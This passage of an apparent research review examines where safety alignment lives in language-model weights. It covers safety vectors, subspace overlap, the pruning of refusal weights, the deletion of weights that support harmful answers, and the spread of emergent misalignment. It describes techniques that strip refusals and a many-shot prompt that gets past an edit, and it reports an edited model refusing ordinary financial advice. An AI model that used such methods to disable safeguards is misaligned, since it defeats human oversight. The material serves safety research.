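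The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the aligned model on five ordinary datasets, covering programming, maths and instructions in three languages, and added half the safety vector to each copy. On three existing sets of harmful questions, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models trained with adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned ones. They computed one vector for each type of fine-tuning and used it for all five datasets.

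Adding −h to the harmful model would restore the aligned weights exactly, so it would certainly have worked. The repaired models had lost their refusals through other training, so their recovery was not guaranteed. That recovery suggests that ordinary and harmful fine-tuning damage refusals in partly similar ways.

This doesn't require h to be close to −δ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has only three weights, one for refusal, one for chat ability and one for everything else. Alignment training changes them by δ = (2, 6, 0). Harmful fine-tuning then changes them by h = (−2, 0, 3), which removes the refusal and adds a change to the third weight. Ordinary fine-tuning of another copy changes its weights by (−2, 1, 0), so that copy also stops refusing.

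Adding −h to the second copy leaves it (0, 1, −3) away from the aligned model. Its refusal weight is back to its aligned value, although the cosine between h and −δ is only 0.18. The repair also changes the third weight by −3, a change that came from neither alignment training nor ordinary fine-tuning. Restored refusals are therefore evidence that harmful training reverses part of what alignment added, but they don't show that it reverses the rest or that it does nothing else.

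The sign flip might work without recovering anything from alignment training. Harmful fine-tuning makes harmful answers more probable, so a small step in the opposite direction makes them less probable, as happened with toxic text in GPT-2. RESTA's repaired models all started from the aligned version, so they probably still had much of their alignment training. A stricter test would add −h to a base model and check whether it started refusing the way the aligned model does.

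Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, argue that the flipped vector, −h, contains more than safety because h is the sum of two parts: a loss of safety, which occupies relatively few directions, and "general suppression", which makes the model worse at other tasks. To separate the two parts, they ran an aligned model on 128 harmful requests with refusals and found the main directions in its layers' outputs. They kept only the part of −h that lay along these directions.

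They compared this filtered vector with RESTA's whole vector in models that had lost their refusals after fine-tuning on two text classification tasks. The table shows accuracy on each task and the share of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, that the models refused.

| Model | Task | Accuracy: no repair | Accuracy: RESTA | Accuracy: LSSF | Refusals: no repair | Refusals: RESTA | Refusals: LSSF |
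|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | News topics | 91% | 92% | 92% | 9% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yahoo questions | 68% | 63% | 68% | 20% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | News topics | 86% | 69% | 85% | 4% | 51% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yahoo questions | 63% | 25% | 64% | 4% | 33% | 100% |

The whole vector worked almost as well as the filtered one in Qwen, but in Llama it cut accuracy on the Yahoo task by 38 percentage points and restored refusals for only a third of the requests. If harmful training only reversed safety training, there would have been nothing to filter out.

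LSSF also amplifies the strongest directions it keeps, so part of its advantage in this comparison may come from a larger push along them. And because the filter comes from the aligned model's activations, the experiment doesn't show that anyone could identify the safety part from h alone.

### Comparing the updates directly

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind these repairs in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They used the base and aligned versions of five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. They also made a safety-tuned version of each base model by training it only on answers labelled safe. The weight change from this tuning should reflect safety more directly than the full difference between the base and aligned weights does.

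They began by finding the main directions of each alignment delta with singular value decomposition, a method that splits a matrix into directions and ranks them by how much of the matrix they account for. The k largest directions make up what they call the alignment subspace. If the columns of U are these directions, the part of another weight change Δ that lies in the subspace is

Δ_parallel = UUᵀΔ

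This is the same kind of projection as the rrᵀ in abliteration, but with many directions instead of one.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful examples. If harmful training undid alignment, one would expect more of the harmful update than of the maths update to lie in the alignment subspace. They measured this as the share of the update's squared size:

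share = ‖Δ_parallel‖² / ‖Δ‖²

They found no such difference. For both updates, the share rose steadily with the number of directions, just as it did for random subspaces.

They also tested how these parts of the updates affected a model's behaviour. Keeping only the part of the maths update in the alignment subspace improved maths more than keeping an equally large part in random directions. The researchers report the same pattern for harm, though the differences could be small. In Llama 3.2 1B, the full harmful update raised the average harm score from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale of 1 to 5. When they kept only the part of the update in three quarters of the directions, the score reached 3.66 for the alignment subspace and 3.56 for a random one.

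Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the main directions of the alignment delta are ones in which any training has a strong effect. If so, removing those directions from a fine-tuning update should reduce both harm and useful learning. To test this, they fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the part of the update that lay in those directions. Both harmfulness and maths performance fell. Deleting these directions reduced maths performance more than deleting random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

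Their most direct comparison asks which updates share the same main directions. For updates A and B, let Q_A and Q_B hold the leading directions, and let k_A and k_B be the number of directions in each. The overlap is

MSO = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

MSO stands for mode subspace overlap. The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between each direction of A and each direction of B. The score is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. In a space with d dimensions, random subspaces have an expected overlap of max(k_A, k_B)/d.

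Suppose A's leading directions are the x and y axes of three-dimensional space and B's are the x and z axes. They share one axis, so the numerator is 1 and the overlap is 1/2, which is below the chance level of 2/3. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the chance level for two pairs of directions would be about 0.0005, so an overlap of 1/2 would be very strong.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The most similar pair was the maths and harmful updates in the ordinary aligned models, and the maths and safety updates in the safety-tuned models. The harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair and were sometimes the least similar, even though their examples came from the same collection. The pattern also held when safety tuning used only direct preference optimisation.

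The overlap measure ignores signs, because a subspace that contains a direction also contains its reverse. An update that exactly reversed alignment training would score 1 against the alignment delta, but so would an update that repeated it, so a high score would not have shown that harmful training was a reversal. The results do rule out an exact reversal, because the harmful and alignment updates were not the most similar pair. *AsFT* also found that the two barely overlap.

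The maths and harmful updates may resemble each other partly because both came from short fine-tuning runs on the same aligned model, whereas alignment training started from the base model and went through more stages. But this doesn't explain why the maths update resembled the safety update so closely in the safety-tuned models, since those two runs started from different weights.

### Small changes that the comparison could miss

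Ponkshe and colleagues take their results as evidence that safety is entangled with general learning. The results may show only that safety does not dominate the largest directions of the weight change, because the overlap measure ranks directions by size and could miss a small change that has a large effect on refusal.

Their test on activations illustrates the problem. Harmful and ordinary prompts activated many of the same main directions, and two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to the ordinary ones. Yet the probes in the previous section could often distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A probe needs only one useful direction out of thousands, and that direction may have little effect on an overlap score.

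Different stages of training also change the weights by very different amounts. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, found that in several families of released models, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights by about 15% of their overall size, while direct preference optimisation moved them by only about 0.01% to 0.1%. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by squared size, so a change 150 times as large counts 22,500 times as much.

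The small updates from preference optimisation nevertheless had a much larger effect for their size. Shiromani compared each update's effect on a model's next-token probabilities with that of a random weight change of the same size. The update's effect was about 5 times as large for supervised fine-tuning and roughly 400 to 23,000 times as large for preference optimisation. If a model learns much of its refusal behaviour during preference optimisation, a comparison based on the largest weight changes could easily miss that behaviour. This is only a possibility, because Shiromani measured these effects on ordinary text and did not study safety.

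Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, describe a small change that could work this way. They trained small models on an artificial language in which safety depended on the combination of task and object, just as "design" is harmless with "a cycle" but not with "a bomb". They ran similar tests on Llama models where they could. Safety training slightly changed the MLP weights. These changes acted mainly on unsafe inputs, moving those inputs toward the null space, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero.

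Suppose a matrix passes every input through unchanged, and that harmless requests reach it as (1, 0) and harmful ones as (0, 1). Safety training could subtract a matrix that copies the second number and sets the first to zero. Harmful requests would then give (0, 0), while harmless ones would still give (1, 0). This change has only one direction, so among the weight changes from real alignment training, much larger changes to style and format could hide it.

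Harmful training can also reverse a behaviour without reversing the weight change that produced it. Suppose a model refuses a request when wx is greater than t, where x is the strength of the model's internal signal that the request is harmful, and w and t are learned. The base model has w = 0 and t = 1, so it never refuses. Alignment training raises w to 2, so the model now refuses a request with x = 1. If harmful training then raises t to 3, the model stops refusing that request, but w is still 2.

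Harmful training could stop this refusal by returning w to 0, which would reverse the alignment training. It could also raise t to 3 and leave w unchanged. The model would stop refusing either way, but in the second case the cosine between the alignment and harmful updates is 0. Lee and colleagues' experiment with frozen layers suggests that such alternatives also exist in real models.

Direct evidence also shows that a small part of the alignment delta can control refusal. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reset about 1% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their base-model values, which removed refusals but left most of the model's abilities intact.

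The partly restored model scored 79.5% on school maths problems, the aligned model 81.0%, and the base model 4.0% when prompted to act as an assistant. On the instruction-following test, the partly restored model scored 71.7%, the aligned model 74.7%, and the base model 27.5%. The small part of the delta that controlled refusal was therefore largely separate from the parts that supported these abilities. It also differs from the set of weights that Orgad and colleagues found to support harmful answers themselves.

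With the 1% of weights restored, the model's answers to harmful requests scored higher for harm than the base model's did, probably because it had kept the aligned model's ability to follow instructions and write useful answers. The method falls between reversal and training toward harm, because it returns weights to their old values but the researchers used a harm score to learn which weights to restore.

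### Opposite training runs are not mirror images

RESTA flips the sign of a single fine-tuning run. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, instead use two small runs, one that trains a behaviour and one that trains its opposite. They subtract one weight change from the other to get a behaviour vector:

w = Δ₊ − Δ₋

If the two kinds of training were exact opposites, Δ₋ would equal −Δ₊, and the second run would add no information. But both runs also teach the model things unrelated to the behaviour, such as the length and format of the example answers.

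Suppose one weight controls the behaviour and another controls the format. The first training run changes them by (1, 3) and the second by (−1, 3). The runs change the behaviour in opposite directions, but the cosine between them is 0.8 because both make the same, larger change to the format. Subtracting the second update from the first gives (2, 0), which leaves only the difference in behaviour. A shared change like this could help explain why all the updates in Ponkshe and colleagues' study overlapped more than expected by chance.

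Fierro and Roger used their vectors to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and to make models misaligned. Adding a vector to the weights often changed behaviour in a wider range of situations than adding one to the activations, and it had a stronger effect before general abilities deteriorated. When ordinary fine-tuning had made a model more sycophantic or less likely to refuse harmful requests, the method partly reversed the change and preserved what the model had learned. The reversal may have been partial because the behaviour vector doesn't fully capture how ordinary training weakens refusals.

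They also built an "evil" direction in the weights and measured the cosine similarity between it and other fine-tuning updates. This gave preliminary evidence that the similarity can flag updates that cause emergent misalignment, even if the model never misbehaves during testing. Unlike the overlap measure, a cosine distinguishes a direction from its reverse. A high similarity to the evil direction would show that an update resembles training toward bad behaviour. Testing whether the update also resembles the removal of alignment would require comparing it with −δ.

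The direction that adds safety may depend on what else a model is learning. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, trained a pair of adapters for each of eight professional fields, including medicine and law. Both adapters learned the same field, but one was also trained on safety examples. On average, attacks with harmful prompts succeeded 69.8% of the time without the safety examples and 1.4% of the time with them. The difference between the two adapters is the safety correction for that field.

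The corrections for different fields had a cosine of 0.028, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions. The cosine may be low partly because of accidental differences between training runs. But repairs based on a shared safety direction also did poorly. Two methods that estimated this direction from the difference between an aligned model and its base reduced the rate of successful attacks from 54.1% to 46.8% and 43.6%.

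RESTA successfully used the same safety vector on models trained for quite different tasks, which seems to conflict with this result. The results may differ because RESTA repaired models that had once been aligned, while the paired adapters belonged to base models that had never learned to refuse. Repairing a damaged mechanism may require much the same change each time, even if there are many ways to build one from scratch. If so, no single vector represents safety in general, and harmful training can at most reverse the particular version of safety that a model has learned.

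### How far a weight change can be stretched

Experiments with narrower changes give some idea of how far past the base model one could subtract an alignment delta before the model breaks. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) interpolated between the weights of pairs of models fine-tuned for different levels of a style trait, with one model at 0 and the other at 1. The trait changed smoothly between them and kept changing outside that range, until about −1 and 2. Beyond those points, performance deteriorated and results became unstable.

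Those models differed only by low-rank adapters, so the same limits may not apply to an alignment delta. For small weight changes, Shiromani's formula implies that the KL divergence between a model's output probabilities before and after the change grows with the square of the change's size. A change 1.5 times as large should therefore produce about 2.25 times the divergence.

Shiromani also enlarged real training updates to 1.5 times their size and tested whether the models kept their gains in maths. The results were inconclusive, partly because 10 of the 21 models in one test already did worse than their starting points before the enlargement. The larger updates often broke the format of the answers before they damaged the arithmetic. Shiromani cites another 2026 study in which the gains peaked when the update was enlarged by only 5% and had faded when it was enlarged by 50%.

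Broken output can easily look like a change in safety. A program that detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" will count gibberish as compliance. Broken output can also look like a recovery of alignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers added a misaligned direction to a model's activations and counted answers that were both misaligned and coherent. The rate of these answers rose as the direction was added more strongly, then fell when the model stopped writing fluently.

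Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of two doses. At the lower dose, all 100 are coherent and 60 are harmful. At the higher dose, only 10 are coherent, and 8 of those are harmful. The share of all answers that are both coherent and harmful falls from 60% to 8%, while the share of coherent answers that are harmful rises from 60% to 80%. In an extreme case from the original toxicity experiment, Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 to make toxic text less probable. The rate of toxic outputs fell to zero, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion.

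A convincing test of an enlarged or subtracted delta would measure fluency and ordinary abilities as well as harm. It would also include random weight changes of the same size, because those can also stop a model from refusing. Peng and colleagues report that random changes larger than half the size of the original weights broke models completely.

Researchers have run only part of this test on a real alignment delta. Peng and colleagues tested 20 steps between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, in both a plain text format and the chat format. But they scored only refusals, and their detector miscounted some of the base model's answers in the chat format. Arora and colleagues varied the share of weights they restored instead of the strength of the subtraction. Maths scores held up over a wide range of shares, then dropped sharply.

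Neither study subtracted more than the full difference in weights between a chat model and its base model, and no published experiment seems to have done so and tested the result for both harm and fluency. *Emulated Disalignment* came closest, but it reversed the alignment signal in a model's output probabilities, and reversing it in the weights may have a different effect.

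## What harmful answers depend on, tested by deleting weights

Comparing weight changes shows how training altered a model, but not which weights a behaviour depends on. Researchers test this more directly by deleting chosen weights (setting them to zero) and measuring which abilities the model loses.

### Deleting the weights that refusals need

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusal in two Llama-2 chat models. Deleting billions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of each deletion. Let L be the model's loss on an answer, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by about

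ΔL ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

The last factor is the gradient, which a computer can calculate for every weight at once. Wei and colleagues averaged the absolute value of this estimate over the model's refusals of harmful requests, and separately over answers to harmless instructions. Their safety weights were those that ranked high for refusals but not for answers to harmless instructions.

Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised its compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six language tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. Deleting the top-ranked weights without sparing those needed for harmless answers lowered accuracy to about 0.35, so refusal evidently relies on many weights that ordinary language also needs. The fall from 0.58 to just above 0.5 is a noticeable loss if a broken model scores 0.35. The compliance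 figure may be too high, because the test counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance.

The researchers then froze the safety weights and fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. After 100 examples, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests when no weights were frozen and 89% when the top-ranked 67% were frozen. Fine-tuning can therefore stop a model from refusing most harmful requests without changing the weights whose deletion has the same effect. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

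Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, question whether a fixed set of safety weights exists at all. They ran several identification methods on ten sets of harmful requests and compared the resulting lists of weights:

overlap = weights on all ten lists / weights on at least one list

With the gradient method, the overlap fell from 0.28–0.46 to 0.15–0.26 after the researchers removed the weights that harmless answers need. They conclude that either no well-defined safety region exists or current methods cannot reliably find one.

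But this measure is strict. Suppose ten lists share 30 weights and each also has 10 weights that no other list has. Three quarters of every list is common to all ten, yet the overlap is only 0.23, because the lists contain 130 different weights in total and share 30. Ten random lists, each with 1% of the weights, would have almost nothing in common. The results are therefore consistent with a shared core of weights, plus others that vary with the requests used to find them.

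### Deleting the weights that harmful answers need

Orgad and colleagues, in a study published in April 2026 and revised in August, searched for the weights that help a model produce harmful answers. They disabled refusal in a copy of each model, collected its answers to harmful requests, and gave every weight in the original model a score:

s = w · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss on the harmful answers. Weights with strongly negative scores make those answers more likely, while weights with strongly positive scores make them less likely. In an invented example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it raises the loss by about 0.1 and multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by about 0.90. If the gradient were +0.2, deleting the weight would multiply that probability by about 1.11.

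To spare harmless abilities, the researchers also scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, and protected every weight with a large effect in either direction. They then deleted the weights that ranked highest for supporting harmful answers, except the protected ones. The deleted weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.001% is about 80,000.

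The main tests used aligned models from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers disabled refusal and wrote the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. They scored each answer from 0 for a refusal or harmless reply to 1 for full, usable compliance. The table shows the largest reductions in this score for which the model lost no more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions.

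| Model | Harm score before deletion | Harm score after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 0.06 |

These requests came from the same collection the researchers had used to find the weights. On 150 requests from another collection, with the same two attacks, the edited models scored 0.35, 0.13 and 0.46. The unedited Llama scored 0.67 on those requests, so deletion roughly halved its score. Deletion does reduce harmful answers, but a good deal of harmful ability can remain in some models.

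Controls suggest that the choice of weights mattered. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network changed almost nothing, and deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harm less than deleting the top-ranked ones. But the method does not isolate every ability it targets. When the researchers applied it to weights that support factual answers, both factual accuracy and harmful ability fell.

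Orgad and colleagues identified weights using one category of harmful request, excluding any examples that also belonged to a second category. Deleting those weights reduced harmful answers in the second category too. The weights identified for different harmful categories also overlapped more with one another than with those identified for trivia questions. This agrees with the spread of compliance across categories in Kabir and Tiganj's models, and suggests that different kinds of harmful answer share some mechanisms.

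Deletion shows that a model needs these weights to give harmful answers in its usual way, but not that the weights are enough to produce such answers or that they contain the dangerous knowledge. The model could keep that knowledge elsewhere and lose only a step needed to turn it into an answer. One attack, which put 16 made-up exchanges in the prompt showing an assistant complying with harmful requests, got around the deletion in Llama. Under this attack, the edited model scored 0.245 and the original 0.218.

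### Producing, refusing and recognising harm

Deleting the harmful-answer weights raised Llama's refusal rate from 85% to 99% and left Qwen2.5-14B's at 100%. Deleting the refusal weights cut Llama's refusal rate to between 6% and 11%, depending on the method, and the model gave harmful answers freely. Each ability can therefore be lost while the other remains, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. The two sets of weights barely overlapped.

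Refusal depends on weights in a few consecutive layers, while the few weights that support harmful answers are spread across much of the network's depth. In Llama, deleting the refusal weights in just five consecutive layers out of 32 had as much effect as deleting them throughout the model. Six or seven layers were enough in the larger Qwen models. For harmful answers, Llama required a range of at least 16 layers, and even half the layers were not enough in the Qwen models.

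To test whether the models could recognize harm, the researchers asked them if requests were harmful and why. After the deletion, the models refused nearly every request for an explanation, even though explaining why something is harmful is harmless. The researchers got around these refusals by supplying the first words of the answer.

With that help, Llama still labelled all harmful requests as harmful, but also gave that label to 32% of harmless ones, up from 2%. Qwen2.5-14B recognised 90% of harmful requests, down from 99%. Explanation quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen. The models therefore kept most of their ability to recognise and explain harm when they lost harmful answers, but the deletion made them worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

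Deleting refusal weights sometimes damaged recognition more. Qwen2.5-14B recognised only 18% of harmful requests after deletion with Wei and colleagues' method, and 63% after a second method, which removed weights that hold harmful answers back. Some of its explanations became absurd, such as that a request about pirating software was harmful because "pirate software" was ambiguous and might mean software from pirate ships. Evidently, a reversal method can damage a model's stated judgement of harm without teaching it harmful answers. Harmful reinforcement learning, by contrast, mostly left such judgements intact.

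Deleting the harmful-answer weights had side effects that ordinary benchmarks missed. Orgad and colleagues asked the edited models for harmless financial advice, a subject close to the fraud and insider trading that models learn to refuse. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Qwen2.5-14B still answered most of the questions, but it apologised first in 73% of its replies. Either the deleted weights also play some role in legitimate answers, or deleting them makes the refusal gate too sensitive.

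### Base models and the effect of alignment training

If alignment training only added a gate, the weights behind harmful answers should be about as easy to separate from other abilities in a base model as in an aligned one. Orgad and colleagues measured how much they could reduce harm in each by deleting weights, while losing at most 5 points of trivia accuracy. For this test, they supplied the opening of a harmful answer but did not disable refusal. They cut the harm score by 47.5% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 92.2% in its aligned version. In Mistral-7B, they cut it by 18.3% in the base version and by 65.5% in a version trained to follow instructions but without explicit safety training.

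The two larger Qwen models do not show this contrast. Their base versions allowed cuts of about 93%, almost the same as in their aligned versions. The researchers note that these base models already refused many harmful requests, which suggests that their pretraining text included examples of aligned behaviour. Both base models refused even more often after the deletion, so some of the apparent separation may come from a stronger refusal gate.

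Disabling refusal before the test removes most of this ambiguity. The researchers disabled it in OLMo-3-7B at each stage of alignment training, then ran the test with the same limit on lost accuracy.

| OLMo-3 training stage | Cut in harm score with refusal intact | Cut in harm score with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37.1% | Not tested |
| Second phase of pretraining | 46.4% | Not tested |
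| Training on long texts | 70.4% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, most of the separation disappeared once refusal was gone, because the deletion had mainly strengthened the refusal gate. After preference optimisation, the separation persisted without refusal. The difference is clearer if we allow a loss of up to 10 points of trivia accuracy, with cuts of 38.5%, 94.1% and 95.6% for the last three stages.

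Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training first adds a refusal gate and then makes harmful answers depend on fewer weights. They acknowledge that they cannot attribute the second step to preference optimisation itself, because each OLMo stage added new data and more training as well as a new method. A controlled comparison would have to vary these separately. The jump during training on long texts also shows that some separation can appear before any alignment training.

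This means that removing refusals from a fully aligned model does not restore the internal organisation of its base model, though subtracting the whole alignment delta would. With refusal disabled, deleting weights could cut harm by 82.3% in the aligned Llama, compared with 47.5% in its base version. The answer may be different for a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo at that stage, with refusal disabled, the cut was 38.5%, close to the 37.1% after initial pretraining, although the two tests used different attacks.

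The researchers disabled refusal by deleting weights. Abliteration is usually a narrower edit, so it probably also preserves how the weights behind harmful answers are organised. The effect of harmful fine-tuning is harder to predict. It could make harmful answers depend on more weights again, or it could disable refusal and leave that organisation unchanged. Repeating the deletion test on models after harmful fine-tuning would help decide between these possibilities.

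The separation also varied with model size. Among aligned Qwen2.5 models, the researchers found no useful separation at 1.5 billion parameters, separation with substantial side effects at 7 billion, and the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and a trend within one family is weak evidence about much larger systems.

### How preference training can change so much with small weight changes

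Preference optimisation changes a model's weights little, which seems hard to reconcile with the claim that later alignment training reorganises harmful abilities. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used preference training to make GPT-2 medium, a small model without refusals, less toxic, then examined what had happened to the toxic material.

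They began with the MLP layers, whose output is a sum over many small units called neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the incoming activation, and the vector kᵢ determines how strongly neuron i responds to it. The function σ turns weak or negative responses into values near zero, and vᵢ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. Some of these output vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

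Preference training cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left the toxic output vectors almost unchanged. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many small changes in earlier layers shifted the incoming activations so that the toxic neurons responded less.

Suppose that x · k is 2 before training and 0.2 afterwards, and that σ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The neuron then adds a tenth as much toxic content, although k and v are the same as before. Multiplying k by 10 would bring x · k back to 2. The researchers did this to just seven neurons, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started.

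This reversal used no toxic examples, and it did not recreate the original model. GPT-2 became as toxic as it was before preference training, but it still predicted ordinary text slightly worse. Its perplexity on that text was 21.7 before preference training, 23.34 afterwards, and 23.30 with the seven neurons amplified.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that weaker activation of toxic neurons explains only part of the fall in toxicity after preference training. In four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-3.1-8B, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their values after preference training. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, some of which reduced toxic content while others promoted its opposite.

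Amplifying seven neurons can therefore restore toxicity even though most of preference training's effect came from changes elsewhere in the model. An edit that reverses a behaviour shows one place where the behaviour can be controlled, but training may have changed it somewhere else. The same caution applies to abliteration and to deleting refusal weights.

These findings suggest another explanation for the concentration that Orgad and colleagues report. A base model might have two routes to a harmful answer, so that deleting one leaves the other. If preference training weakened the second route by changing many weights slightly, deleting the first would then stop the answer. Harmful ability would look more concentrated, although training had moved no knowledge. The deletion tests cannot distinguish this from a deeper reorganisation. In both cases, removing refusal alone would leave the second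 route weak, so the model would still differ from its base version.

Safety could depend on a small share of the weights even if, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, it has no distinct subspace. They compared the largest directions of weight change, and that comparison could easily miss tens of thousands of weights among billions.

### Fine-tuning after the deletion

Further training can test whether loss of refusal is enough to bring harmful answers back. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned original and edited models on harmless instructions, which is known to weaken refusals. The harm score on direct requests reached 0.300 for the original Llama and 0.036 for the edited one. The scores were much closer in Qwen2.5-32B, at 0.224 for the original and 0.153 for the edited model. At least in Llama, most of the harm that follows harmless fine-tuning seems to depend on the deleted weights.

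Fine-tuning the edited models on 30 harmful examples only partly restored their harmful answers. The automatic scorer made the recovery look more complete than it was, so the researchers had a second model rate from 1 to 10 how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. The original models had a median rating of 9 after the same training, while many more of the edited models' answers scored between 1 and 4. When asked to build a tool for generating fake reviews, the original Llama described the tool's features in detail. The edited Llama gave only a name and a one-sentence description, but the automatic scorer still gave its answer 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the original's.

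With only 30 examples, the experiment cannot show whether longer training would close the gap.

### Harmful compliance and emergent misalignment

The final experiments tested whether the weights behind harmful answers also produce emergent misalignment. The researchers deleted these weights and then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Broad misalignment sometimes fell, but not consistently. A model can therefore become broadly malicious without many of the weights it uses to answer harmful requests.

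Weights chosen specifically for bad advice had a much larger effect. To find them, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one subject, had it answer 1,000 further questions, and scored the original model's weights on those answers. When they deleted the top-ranked weights from the original model and then trained it on the bad advice, far fewer of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The top-ranked weights for the three subjects overlapped more with one another than with those for trivia questions.

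The edited models still learned to give bad advice on the subject of their training about as well as unedited ones, but the deletion mostly stopped the behaviour from spreading beyond that subject. In Qwen2.5-14B, deleting the weights for extreme sports also made the model noticeably worse at programming.

If compliance and malice relied on the same weights, deleting the weights behind harmful answers should have reliably reduced emergent misalignment. It did not, which suggests that they rely on at least partly different weights. This evidence is weaker than the double dissociation between refusing and producing harm because it comes from a test in only one direction. A test in the other direction would delete the weights behind emergent misalignment and check whether the model still complied with harmful requests.

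The revised paper is more cautious on this point than the version accepted at the ICML conference, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (2026). The accepted version's abstract argued that emergent misalignment occurs because harmful abilities are concentrated in a small set of weights, so fine-tuning that engages these weights in one subject can trigger misalignment in others. The revision still links emergent misalignment to a small shared set of weights, but an added comparison indicates that this set is largely separate from the one behind harmful compliance.

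## Lost refusals and a malicious character

Orgad and colleagues' deletion tests suggest that harmful compliance and emergent misalignment depend on at least partly different weights. The two are harder to tell apart in a model's behaviour, because researchers use the same name for two outcomes. In one, a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests in one area also stops refusing them in others, and may write malware when a user asks for it. In the other, a model gives malicious answers to harmless questions, for example by suggesting a bank robbery to someone who asks for ways to make money quickly.

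### Refusals lost in other areas

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, compared a reversal method with harmful fine-tuning on the first outcome. They took aligned 7-billion-parameter models from the Mistral and Qwen families, collected each model's own refusals in one area, and trained the model to make those refusals less probable. The training data contained no harmful answers. For a request x and a refusal y, the loss was the average of

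L = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π_new(y|x) / π_aligned(y|x)))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. If ρ is the ratio of the refusal's new probability to its old one, the pressure to lower it further is 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β). With β = 1, this pressure starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the refusal is a tenth as probable as before. Training therefore eases off as refusals become rare, which limits the damage to other abilities.

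The loss does not specify what should replace a refusal. In one setup, Qwen produced pieces of code instead of answers, and the researchers had to train all its weights to make it comply.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other copies on the same requests, but with answers from other models. The table shows the share of requests each model refused after they targeted refusals in the area they called safety.

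| Model | Area | Aligned | Unlearned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Safety (targeted) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 25.8% |
| Mistral | Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 17.0% |
| Mistral | Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral | Toxicity | 100% | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| Qwen | Safety (targeted) | 98.0% | 18.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen | Cybersecurity | 93.0% | 13.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen | Bias | 100% | 62.0% | 34.5% |
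| Qwen | Toxicity | 100% | 71.0% | 62.0% |

Unlearning refusals and training toward harm both weakened refusals well outside the targeted area, and in Mistral they did so to a similar extent. The unlearned models were never trained on harmful answers, so such answers cannot explain the spread in those models. A more likely explanation is that refusals in different areas share a mechanism, which would also explain why compliance spread across categories in Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-trained models.

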